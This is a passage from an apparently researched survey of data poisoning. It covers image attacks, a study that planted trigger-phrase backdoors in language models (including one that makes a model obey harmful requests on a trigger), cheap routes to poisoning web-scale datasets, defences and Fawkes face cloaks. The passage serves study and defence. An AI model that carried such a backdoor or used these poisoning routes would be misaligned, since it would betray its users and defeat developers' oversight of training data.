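With 250 poisons, making the training set ten times as large reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 14%, and Convex Polytope's from 49% to 2%. The additional clean images evidently counteracted the poisons. However, the smaller dataset had only 250 images per class, so the poisons replaced every image in the base class. Part of the difference may come from having no clean examples of that class.

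*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result for backdoors in language models that generate text. The AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor writes normally until it encounters the trigger, then produces gibberish.

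Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for a model of that size.

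Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution, but this can't fully explain the result, because the number of poisons also mattered far more than the amount of clean text when the model's size stayed the same. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

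These results concern backdoors in text, and they probably don't carry over to the targeted attacks on images. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it. A target photograph of a frog resembles many clean photographs of frogs, and training on each of them pushes the network towards the correct label. The attacker could also write anything in the poisoned documents, with no equivalent of the perturbation bound, and put the trigger in the test input. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not show that the backdoors would survive developers' later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

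### How much of a dataset an outsider can control

A poisoning budget is realistic only if an attacker could get that many poisons into the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source for each class supplied from 5 images (for frogs) to 14 (for dogs). An attacker who controls one website might control roughly a tenth of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, that would be 0.01% of the images, a fifth of the smaller ImageNet budget in *Witches' Brew*.

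Larger collections have a different weakness. Many of them are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on them downloads the images separately. If the domain that hosts an image has expired, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different image from the same address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked every domain in ten such datasets to see which were for sale in August 2022. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset.

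In the abstract of a talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini describes buying expired domains and gaining control of 0.01% of each of several datasets. However, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and their estimates apply to the period before they warned the maintainers. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. A trainer can compare the hash of each downloaded image with the one in the list and discard any image that doesn't match.

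Hashes help only if the image was clean when the maintainers listed it. They don't stop someone from perturbing a photo before posting it, which is how both cloaks and many targeted attacks would enter a dataset. A hash check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

Outsiders can also alter text collections. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site publishes periodic snapshots. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when each article would be copied. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after editors removed it from the site. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training set for language models. That is a far larger share than the 250 documents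 of Souly and colleagues represented.

### When the publisher also writes the caption

An attacker who buys an expired domain can change only the image, because the caption is fixed in the dataset's list. Publishing a new page gives the attacker control of both, because the collectors usually extract the caption automatically from the page. Contrastive image-text models, such as CLIP, learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so the caption takes the place of the label. An attacker who controls the caption is therefore no longer bound by the clean-label restriction, and could post a photograph of an otter, or several similar ones, with captions that describe a dog.

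In 2021, Carlini and Terzis studied poisoning against models of this kind, with an attacker who could change both images and captions. Carlini and colleagues cite that study as evidence that attacks on uncurated data often need to poison only 0.01% of the training set. They add that some attacks have worked with as little as 0.001%. These fractions are much smaller than the 1% common in tests on CIFAR-10, although 0.01% of a collection of 400 million is still 40,000 images. The attacker also doesn't have to hide the poison from a human inspector, because nobody checks most of the images.

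Buying $60 worth of domains is therefore only partly comparable to the 2021 experiments. The share of images is the same, but the attacker in those experiments could also write the captions. A buyer would have to choose domains whose existing captions suit the attack, or accept whatever captions come with them. A publisher can write the captions but has to guess which pages the collectors will copy.

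### Why some targets are harder to poison

Success also varies between targets, and Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which ones would be hard to poison without running any attacks. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of the time that networks trained on clean data classify the target correctly, counted over many networks and every epoch:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x^t)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(m,n)\text{ with }F_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t}{M\times N}$$

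Here $F_{m,n}(x^t)$ is the label that network $m$ gives the target after epoch $n$, and $y^t$ is the correct label. $M$ is the number of networks and $N$ is the number of epochs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks, each trained for 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 labels per target.

The success rate of gradient matching varied widely across three pictures of cars. It was 22% for the first, which was classified correctly in all but about five of the 4,000 checks. It was 90% for a car with a score of 0.68 and 99% for one with a score of 0.03. The 99% is weak evidence of poisoning's effect, since clean networks almost always misclassified that car anyway.

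The same pattern appeared when the trainer retrained only the last layer. Feature collision succeeded on 28% of the least consistently classified targets and 1% of the most consistently classified ones. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 95% and 50%, respectively. In this test, Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network had classified correctly by the end of training, so errors that occurred without poisoning don't explain the difference.

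A network's final confidence is a poor substitute for this measure. In a test with aeroplanes as targets and "bird" as the false label, the attack succeeded on 47% of the targets with the highest scores and 91% of a group with lower scores. Networks trained without the poison were over 99.8% confident in the correct label for both groups, and slightly more confident for the lower-scoring group. The groups differed in how often networks had misclassified them earlier in training.

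Gradient matching needed a much larger budget on hard targets than on easy ones to reach a similar success rate. On ten hard targets, it succeeded 64% of the time with a budget of 1% and 73% with 5%. On ten easy targets, it succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1%.

The measure separates extremes much better than it ranks ordinary targets. On 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It would therefore explain only a small part of the variation in that attack's success between targets. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.51.

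The false label matters as well. For ships, average success ranged from 67% to 93%, depending on which label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, the poisoning distance, which takes the label into account:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\;F(x^t,\;\theta_c-\eta\,g_t)=y^{\mathrm{adv}}\}$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the weights of a clean network, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the target under the false label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$, the same gradient that Witches' Brew is designed to imitate. The distance is the size of the smallest single step along this gradient that makes the network give the target the false label. If a tiny step is enough, a small change to the weights caused by the poisons may be too. Computing the distance for all nine false labels took 1.3 seconds.

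As expected, for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the false label with the lowest success rate had a larger average distance than the one with the highest. For cats and horses, the order was reversed. The distances for individual targets also overlapped heavily, so the average distance is only a rough guide to which false label will work best.

Xu and colleagues suggest that trainers use these scores to find vulnerable inputs and protect them first. Trainers can only score inputs they already have, such as the images in a test set, so they could not use this method to protect an image of a suitcase that an attacker has yet to bring to the airport.

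### What a sound evaluation reports

The precision of a measured success rate depends more on the number of targets than on the number of trained networks. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of its measured rate over $N$ independent trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 60%, this is about nine percentage points with 30 trials and five with 100. Training eight networks on each poisoned dataset reduces the effect of randomness in training, but not the uncertainty about which targets are easy. In the large test of gradient matching by Xu and colleagues, most attacks succeeded on all eight networks, so the seven networks after the first added little information.

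An attack should be measured on different targets from those used to tune it. Geiping and colleagues tuned their attack on one set of random CIFAR-10 cases and evaluated it on another, and they encouraged later researchers to draw new cases, preferably more than ten. It also helps to report both the average success rate and the rate on the hardest targets, and to state how often networks trained on clean data already assign the false label.

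An evaluation should report the attacker's budget as the number of poisons, the dataset size and the share of the base class that the attacker altered. It should also specify whether the poisons replace clean images or are added to them. Xu and colleagues point out that replacing is notably easier for the attacker, because it removes clean data as well as adding poison. Replacement is a reasonable model of people who perturb their own photos before posting them, but an outsider who uploads new pictures can't remove anyone else's.

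Researchers comparing two attacks need to fix the perturbation bound, pretraining data and augmentation first, and should run at least one test on an architecture that the attacker did not have. If the target is a person or an object, a fair test uses new photographs of that person or object. Tests of tools meant to protect people over several years should also let the trainer change methods after the perturbed photos are online.

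## Defences: filtering, private training and certified voting

In nearly all the tests so far, the trainer used every collected image without checking it. The obvious precaution is to look for poisons and discard them before training. This works well against feature collision, because moving a poison towards the target in feature space also makes it stand out. A poisoned frog image with the features of an aeroplane is still labelled "frog", but its neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes.

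### Checking each image against its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the trainer finds the $k$ images with the closest feature vectors. If the training image's label isn't the most common one among them, the trainer discards the image.

The choice of $k$ matters because the poisons are also each other's neighbours. With five poisons around a target and $k=3$, a poison's three nearest neighbours may all be poisons with the same label. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority. The trainer doesn't know how many poisons there are, but Peri and colleagues found that a $k$ of one to two times the size of the largest class worked well. With a much larger $k$, the neighbourhood extends into other classes and the trainer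 discards too many clean images. The filter also did worse when the target's class was small, because it had too few clean images to outnumber the poisons. Duplicating images in the small classes until all classes were the same size solved this.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on 16 sets of 50 feature collision poisons. It found 799 of the 800 poisons, discarded 0.6% of the clean images and stopped every attack. Against Convex Polytope, it found all 510 poisons and discarded 4.3% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the average of their class, found only half of the feature collision poisons.

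Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can respond by adding more poisons close to the existing ones, so that more of them pass the check. If $k$ equals the class size, the poisons have to make up roughly half of a neighbourhood that large, which means about 25 poisons in a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, but about 2,500 in the full CIFAR-10 training set. Aghakhani and colleagues didn't test this response. Without the extra poisons, Bullseye Polytope withstood the filter better than Convex Polytope, though the filter could stop both attacks by discarding 26 images.

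The near-perfect detection of feature collision poisons probably also depended on strong perturbations, since the poisons contained an overlay of the target. When Han and colleagues ran the same filter on poisons with perturbations of at most 8/255, it detected on average only 34 of 500 feature collision poisons and 65 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons. Even so, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. The filter may have caught the poisons closest to the target, which contribute most to the attack's success.

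De Gaspari and colleagues report a similar pattern with their own filter: the poisons it missed mostly had no effect on the trained network. The filter records the mean and variance of an image's activations at many layers, rather than using only the last layer's features, and compares them with the averages for each class. The trainer discards any image that is closer to another class than to its own.

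### Why gradient-matched poisons pass

A poison made by gradient matching doesn't need the target's features, so it can stay among clean images of its own class. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by 16/255 and a budget of 4% of the training set, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. When the filter discarded 500 images of that class, it removed 248 poisons, compared with 200 expected by chance, and left 1,752 in the training set. When it discarded 1,000 images, it removed 467 poisons, compared with 400 expected by chance.

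The bound was fairly large and the poisons made up two fifths of the class, so the features that the filter treated as normal came partly from the poisons. A smaller budget would avoid that problem, but the nearest-neighbour filter did no better in tests by Han and colleagues, where it found 19 of 500 gradient-matched poisons at a budget of 1% and a bound of 8/255.

### SAGE: looking for images that resemble known poisons

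A trainer who has already identified a few poisons can search for others like them. SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues published in 2026, needs only 22 verified images on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. The trainer compares every other training image $i$ with these and calculates a score:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

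Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate the score. The trainer discards images with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Its score is about 0.85, so the trainer discards it. If its similarity to the clean images is 0.7 instead, its score is about 0.42 and the trainer keeps it. Because there are ten clean images for every poison, the trainer discards an image only if it resembles the poisons much more than the clean images.

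A detector trained on 22 images would overfit severely, so SAGE does not train on them. Han and colleagues trained the feature extractor on CIFAR-100, with an objective that resembles the later search. The extractor had to place images so that a similarity-weighted average of some images' labels predicted the labels of others. Training took about 30 minutes, and filtering 50,000 images took four minutes.

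On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons for each of three attacks and three perturbation bounds. It discarded between 769 and 995 images, a third to a half of them clean. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in at least 95% of trials without a defence and in none after filtering. The table shows the results for gradient matching at a bound of 16/255, with 20 trials per defence. The other filters include Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC, which discards images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

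| Defence | Poisons discarded (of 500) | Images discarded in total | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

The results show SAGE's ability to find poisons more clearly than its advantage over the other filters in stopping this attack. Deep k-NN discarded only 225 of 50,000 images, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisons, so the poisons made up a larger share of what remained, yet the attack still almost always failed. The networks trained after filtering may therefore have had different training settings from the undefended ones, which could explain some of the fall in attack success.

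SAGE was less effective in other tests. On TinyImageNet, it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks, and the one most resistant to the filter still succeeded on 46% of patched images, down from 94%.

The trainer also has to find the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. If 1% of the images are poisons and an inspector recognises 14% of them, the inspector has to check about 1,400 images on average to find two. A forensic expert would presumably do better, and a known incident might already have exposed some poisons. The verified clean images also have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, the filter discarded between 1,500 and 2,200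 clean images.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who adapts to it. They suggest that such an attacker could vary the poisons more, so that the verified ones resemble the others less, though this might make each poison weaker. They also did not test what happens if an inspector mistakes a poison for a clean image.

### Training that limits the effect of each example

Differentially private training doesn't require the trainer to find any poisons. It was designed to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. At each step, the trainer calculates the gradient for each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit (clipping). The trainer then adds the gradients together, adds random noise to the total and updates the weights. No single example can contribute more than the limit, and the noise partly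 hides its contribution.

In its simplest form, this gives a guarantee. If dataset $D'$ differs from $D$ by $m$ inserted or removed examples, then for any outcome of training,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid D']\;\le\;e^{m\kappa}\,\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid D]$$

where $\kappa$ is the privacy parameter, and more noise makes it smaller. (Privacy researchers call it ε, and practical methods usually add a small allowance for failure.) Suppose that $\kappa$ is 0.1 and that a network trained on clean data classifies a certain otter as a dog in 1% of training runs. Ten added poisons can raise this to at most 2.7%. With 500 poisons the factor is $e^{50}$, so the guarantee is useless, though the noise may still weaken the attack.

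Geiping and colleagues tested private training against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Getting the attack's success rate below 15% required so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Their ordinary networks reached about 92%, so the protected ones probably misclassified more than a quarter of ordinary images, an error rate few trainers would accept to prevent an attack on a single image.

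To save computation, however, Geiping and colleagues clipped the total gradient of each batch, whereas standard differentially private training clips each example's gradient. A poisoned example with an unusually large gradient could still dominate its batch. They kept the clipping limit fixed and varied only the noise, because earlier work had identified noise as the important factor. The measured trade-off therefore reflects noisy gradients, and clipping each example's gradient might give a better or worse one.

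An attacker who knows how much noise the trainer adds can adapt by clipping the poisons' gradient and adding fresh noise to it each time they compare it with the target's gradient. Geiping and colleagues describe this as a trivial countermeasure and a good starting point for attacking the defence.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy less in a different test. Peri and colleagues trained feature extractors on images that they had first perturbed for 20 steps, within a bound of 8/255, to make the network err. Such an extractor reacts less to the faint patterns that the polytope attacks rely on to move a poison's features. The defence stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks that had succeeded against ordinary networks, but average accuracy fell from 94% to 85%.

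The loss of nine percentage points isn't directly comparable with the loss of more than 20, because Convex Polytope used five poisons against a pretrained network, while Witches' Brew used 500 against networks trained from scratch. Peri and colleagues also trained the extractors to resist evasion attacks, not poisons, and the attacker computed the poisons on ordinary surrogates. An attacker who expected adversarial training could use surrogates trained the same way. In the same experiment, the nearest-neighbour filter stopped every attack and left accuracy at 93.9%, so Peri and colleagues recommend it for trainers who don't also need protection against evasion.

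### Splitting the data and taking a vote

None of these experiments rules out a better attack. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence with a certificate, a proof that no attack, known or unknown, can alter the classification of a particular test image if it changes the training data by less than a certain amount.

The trainer divides the training set into $k$ parts and trains a separate network on each. To classify an image, the trainer runs all $k$ networks and chooses the label with the most votes. Each image's part depends only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi added up its pixel values, divided the sum by $k$ and used the remainder as the number of the part. Inserting or deleting one image therefore changes only one part. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted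 the images in each part and fixed the random seed.

Suppose 100 networks vote on a picture, with 70 for "frog" and 30 for "ship". Inserting or deleting one training image can change at most one network, so it moves at most one vote from "frog" to "ship". After $r$ such changes, the vote is at worst $70-r$ to $30+r$. "Frog" therefore still wins by at least 51 to 49 after 19 changes, but can lose by 49 to 51 after 21.

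With 20 changes, the vote can be tied at 50 each. The trainer needs a fixed rule for ties, and Levine and Feizi chose the class with the smaller number. CIFAR-10 numbers frogs 6 and ships 8, so "frog" wins the tie and the classification is safe against 20 changes. If the original vote were 70 for "ship" and 30 for "frog", the tie would go to "frog", and the classification would be safe against only 19. In general, the certified number of changes is

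$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ is the number for a rival class $c'$. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival has the smaller class number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula gives $(70-30)/2=20$ in the first case and $(70-31)/2=19.5$, rounded down to 19, in the second.

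Altering an image counts as two changes, deleting the original and inserting the altered version. A perturbation usually changes the sum of the pixel values, which can move the image to another part. The networks trained on the old and new parts may then both change their votes. A certificate for 20 changes therefore covers ten altered images, and one for 19 covers nine. If the sum still gives the same remainder, the image stays in its part and affects only one network, but the certificate has to allow for the worse case.

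The certificate holds however much the attacker alters each image, and it also covers false labels. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it applies to backdoor attacks too, if the attacker's pattern wouldn't fool the networks without poisoned training data.

### What certified voting costs

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given number of changes. The table gives the number of changes at which this share is 50%.

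| Dataset | Networks | Training images per network | Changes at 50% certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.5% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 20 | 89.2% |

A vote among $k$ networks can be certified against at most $k/2$ changes, so large certificates need many networks. But each network then has fewer training images and makes more mistakes. Handwritten digits are easy enough that a network trained on 50 images can be useful. On CIFAR-10, even a network trained on 1,000 images was right only 56% of the time. Voting raised that to 70%, well below the 92% of the ordinary networks in *Witches' Brew*.

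A certificate against nine changes covers only four altered images, while an attacker with the common budget of 1% alters 500. Covering all 500 would require a certificate against 1,000 changes, and therefore at least 2,000 networks with 25 training images each. The certificate gives a lower bound on the number of poisons needed. An attacker limited to faint perturbations would probably need many more than five, because the calculation assumes that every change takes a vote from the correct class.

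Training time is a smaller problem. Each of the 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about a minute and a half to train on one graphics processor, or about 75 minutes for all 50. The trainer also has to run all 50 networks to classify each image.

If the attacker can change only labels, the trainer can safely use all the images, without their labels, to learn a shared feature extractor. Each network in the vote then needs only a few labels. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 392 changed labels and kept 89% accuracy. This variant gives no protection against clean-label attacks, which alter the images used to train the feature extractor.

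A later version, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), divides the data into smaller parts and trains several networks on each part, which improves the certificates. Bagging, another later version, trains each network on its own random subset of the data, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Voting may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most data-efficient training method needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately on a task, then no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ examples.

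With Deep Partition Aggregation, a trainer who has 50,000 images can train 50 networks on 1,000 images each. If 1,000 images are enough for an accurate network, the networks' vote can withstand up to 25 changes to the training set when they nearly all agree. But if only one training image in 1,000 helps to classify a certain test picture, the set contains about 50 helpful images, and an attacker can cancel them by inserting about 50 similar ones with a false label.

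If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the networks use the most data-efficient training method. A constant factor can still matter greatly in practice, for example if it means tolerating 50 poisons instead of ten. A trainer could also gain from more data or from a method that learns from fewer examples. The variant for changed labels uses such a method, because its shared feature extractor greatly reduces the number of labels each network needs.

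The conjecture has been proved in only two special cases, according to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The paper also argues that the conjecture overestimates attacks on overall accuracy, because it lets the attacker choose different poisons for each test image, while an attacker who wants to ruin a whole classifier has to use one set of poisons for all of them. This objection doesn't apply to an attacker with a single target.

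### Removing poisons after training

A trainer may discover the poisons only after the model is trained. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have tried machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights to remove the influence of chosen examples. The idea became important because privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data. In those cases the trainer knows exactly which examples to remove.

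The trainer often knows only some of the poisons. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poisons put the backdoor back into the new model. Their unlearning method for this situation reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) proposes another method and also treats incomplete knowledge of the poisons as a central difficulty.

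Unlearning can be unreliable even when the trainer has identified the poisons. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with the poisons known and found that their effectiveness varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. These tests used flipped labels and backdoors, so they give only indirect evidence about clean-label attacks on a single target.

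Lukas and Kerschbaum had more success with a repair method that doesn't require the trainer to identify any poisons. The trainer changes the model's internal features as much as possible while preserving its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. This removed every backdoor they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. They did not test the method on targeted poisons. The trainer would also find it harder to check the repair in that case, because the model errs only on a picture that the trainer may never have seen.

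## Fawkes and LowKey: cloaks for photos that users publish

A cloak has to make face recognition fail on every future photo of a person, which is far more than the targeted attacks achieved. MetaPoison, for example, barely raised a network's error on birds in general. But users post many of the photos that carry their name, so unlike most attackers, they may be able to alter nearly all the training examples of one class.

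In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built a tool around this advantage. They also thought targeted attacks transferred too poorly and were too easy to detect in feature space.

### How Fawkes computes a cloak

Fawkes runs on the user's own computer and needs only the user's photos, a public collection of labelled faces and a feature extractor for faces. It first chooses a dissimilar identity. The program draws some people at random from the public collection, averages the feature vectors of each person's photos, and measures how far each average is from the nearest of the user's photos. It then picks the person with the largest distance. *Fawkes* includes an illustration in which the user is the actress Gwyneth Paltrow and the dissimilar identity is the actor Patrick Dempsey.

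For each photo $x$ that the user wants to post, the program takes a random photo $x_T$ of the dissimilar person and looks for the perturbation

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\,x\oplus\delta)<\rho$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature extractor and $x\oplus\delta$ is the cloaked photo. The search takes 1,000 steps and adds a penalty whenever the change exceeds the bound $\rho$.

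Fawkes uses almost the same calculation as feature collision in *Poison Frogs*, but that attack aims to get the target itself misclassified. Fawkes moves the features of Alice's photos onto those of a stranger's, so that the system has no photos labelled "Alice" with features near those of her real face. The stranger's photos only provide the features to aim for, so the stranger doesn't have to be in the trainer's database.

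Shan and colleagues moved each photo's features toward those of a real face, rather than as far as possible from the original, because this makes the search faster and avoids extreme feature values that a trainer might notice. Every photo also gets its own perturbation, so the trainer can't work out one common pattern and subtract it from all of them.

DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images. It is meant to follow human judgement more closely than a limit on each pixel does. Shan and colleagues set the limit $\rho$ to 0.007 and described the result as barely detectable on a full-size colour photo. This number does not convert simply to a pixel bound such as 8/255.

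### Why a new photo of Alice matches Bob

Suppose a face recognition system reduces each photo to two numbers and labels a new photo with the name on the nearest stored photo. Alice's real features are at (0, 0), but she has posted only cloaked photos, which the system stores at (10, 0). It also stores Bob's photos at (3, 4).

A street camera now takes an unaltered photo of Alice, with features at (0, 0). The photo is 10 units from her cloaked photos and $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ units from Bob's, so the system identifies her as Bob. If the system accepts only matches within 2 units, it finds no match, which is even better for Alice.

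The cloak works here because somebody in the database looks more like Alice than her cloaked photos do. If the only other person were at (0, 12), the nearest stored photos would be Alice's own, and the system would recognise her despite the cloak. Shan and colleagues measured this effect with PubFig, a collection of photos of 65 public figures. The protection rate, which is the share of the user's new, unaltered photos that the system fails to identify, was 68% when the classifier had to distinguish only two people and over 99% when there were more than six.

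Then a friend posts one uncloaked photo of Alice under her name, with features at (1, 0). The next street photo is only 1 unit from it, so the system recognises her. The number of cloaked photos she has posted makes no difference, because they are all 10 units away.

As a side effect, the system can misidentify the stranger whose face served as the landmark. If they walk past the same camera and the system has no photos of them, its nearest match may well be "Alice".

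### Protection when the extractors differ

Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors, one for each combination of two architectures and two large face collections, WebFace and VGGFace2. They cloaked one person's photos, then took the trainer's role by adding a new last layer to an extractor and training it on PubFig or on FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 public figures. When the user and the trainer used the same extractor, the protection rate was 100%.

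When the tracker's extractor differed from the user's, ordinary cloaks moved the features only slightly in the intended direction. To fix this, Shan and colleagues gave the user's extractor ten epochs of adversarial training, which made it less sensitive to faint patterns. A perturbation that still changes the features of this more robust extractor can't depend on the peculiarities of one model, so it is more likely to change the features that other models compute.

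They tested these robust cloaks with all 16 pairs of user and trainer extractors on both face collections. The protection rate was 100% in 27 of the 32 tests and never below 95%. Without cloaks, the same classifiers misidentified between 4% and 10% of test photos, so ordinary error accounts for very little of this protection. The cloaks also gave 100% protection when the trainer trained a network from scratch on all of WebFace, which has photos of over 10,000 people.

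The trainer in these tests used the photos unaltered, but Shan and colleagues also tried some countermeasures. Rotating, shifting and zooming the training photos had no effect on protection. Blurring them lowered the classifier's accuracy on other people by up to 18% but left protection above 98%. Strong image compression weakened the cloaks, though it reduced normal accuracy more.

Using a more robust extractor worked better for the trainer. When the trainer's extractor had 20 epochs of adversarial training and the user's had three, the protection rate fell to 64%. The user could restore it to 100% by raising the DSSIM bound above 0.01, but this made the cloak more visible. The user also has to choose the bound before posting, without knowing what the trainer will do.

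Filters that look for a few unusual images in a class don't help the trainer much, since all of the user's photos are unusual in the same way. The trainer could still notice that the photos' features are close to a stranger's, or that they form two clusters because some photos are cloaked and some aren't. Shan and colleagues avoided the first check by stopping the search for a cloak before the features reached the stranger's, and the second by choosing a stranger at an average distance instead of the most distant one. Protection stayed at 100% in both cases.

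They acknowledged that a future method might expose photos people had already posted. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) soon argued that this was a fatal weakness of both Fawkes and LowKey.

### The test on commercial services

Shan and colleagues tested cloaks on three commercial face recognition services. They uploaded 50 photos of one co-author to each service, then used 32 other, unaltered photos to see whether the service would recognise that person. They ran the test with uncloaked uploads, with ordinary cloaks and with cloaks from a robust extractor.

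| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures are protection rates. Ordinary cloaks gave no protection against Face++, a Chinese service that Alipay uses to authenticate customers, so the robust extractor was needed.

The robust result comes from only one person's face. Even if the 32 photos were independent tests, 32 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9% for this person. Tests on one person can't show how the rate varies between people, and the results of the earlier attacks varied greatly between targets. The uploaded collection was also tiny compared with a real face search database.

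### Leaked photos and Sybil identities

Few people control every photo of themselves. Employers, newspapers and friends post them too, and a trainer may already have older, uncloaked photos. Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of Clearview, argued in 2020 that a tool like Fawkes had come too late for this reason. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied that other people's photos don't affect a user's cloak, and that a user's cloaked photos would outnumber the old ones over time, according to UChicago CS, the computer science department's news site. Shan told the site that Fawkes works as long as cloaked photos outnumber uncloaked ones.

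In the *Fawkes* experiments on FaceScrub, protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of the user's training photos were uncloaked. At 15%, cloaked photos still outnumber uncloaked ones by more than five to one.

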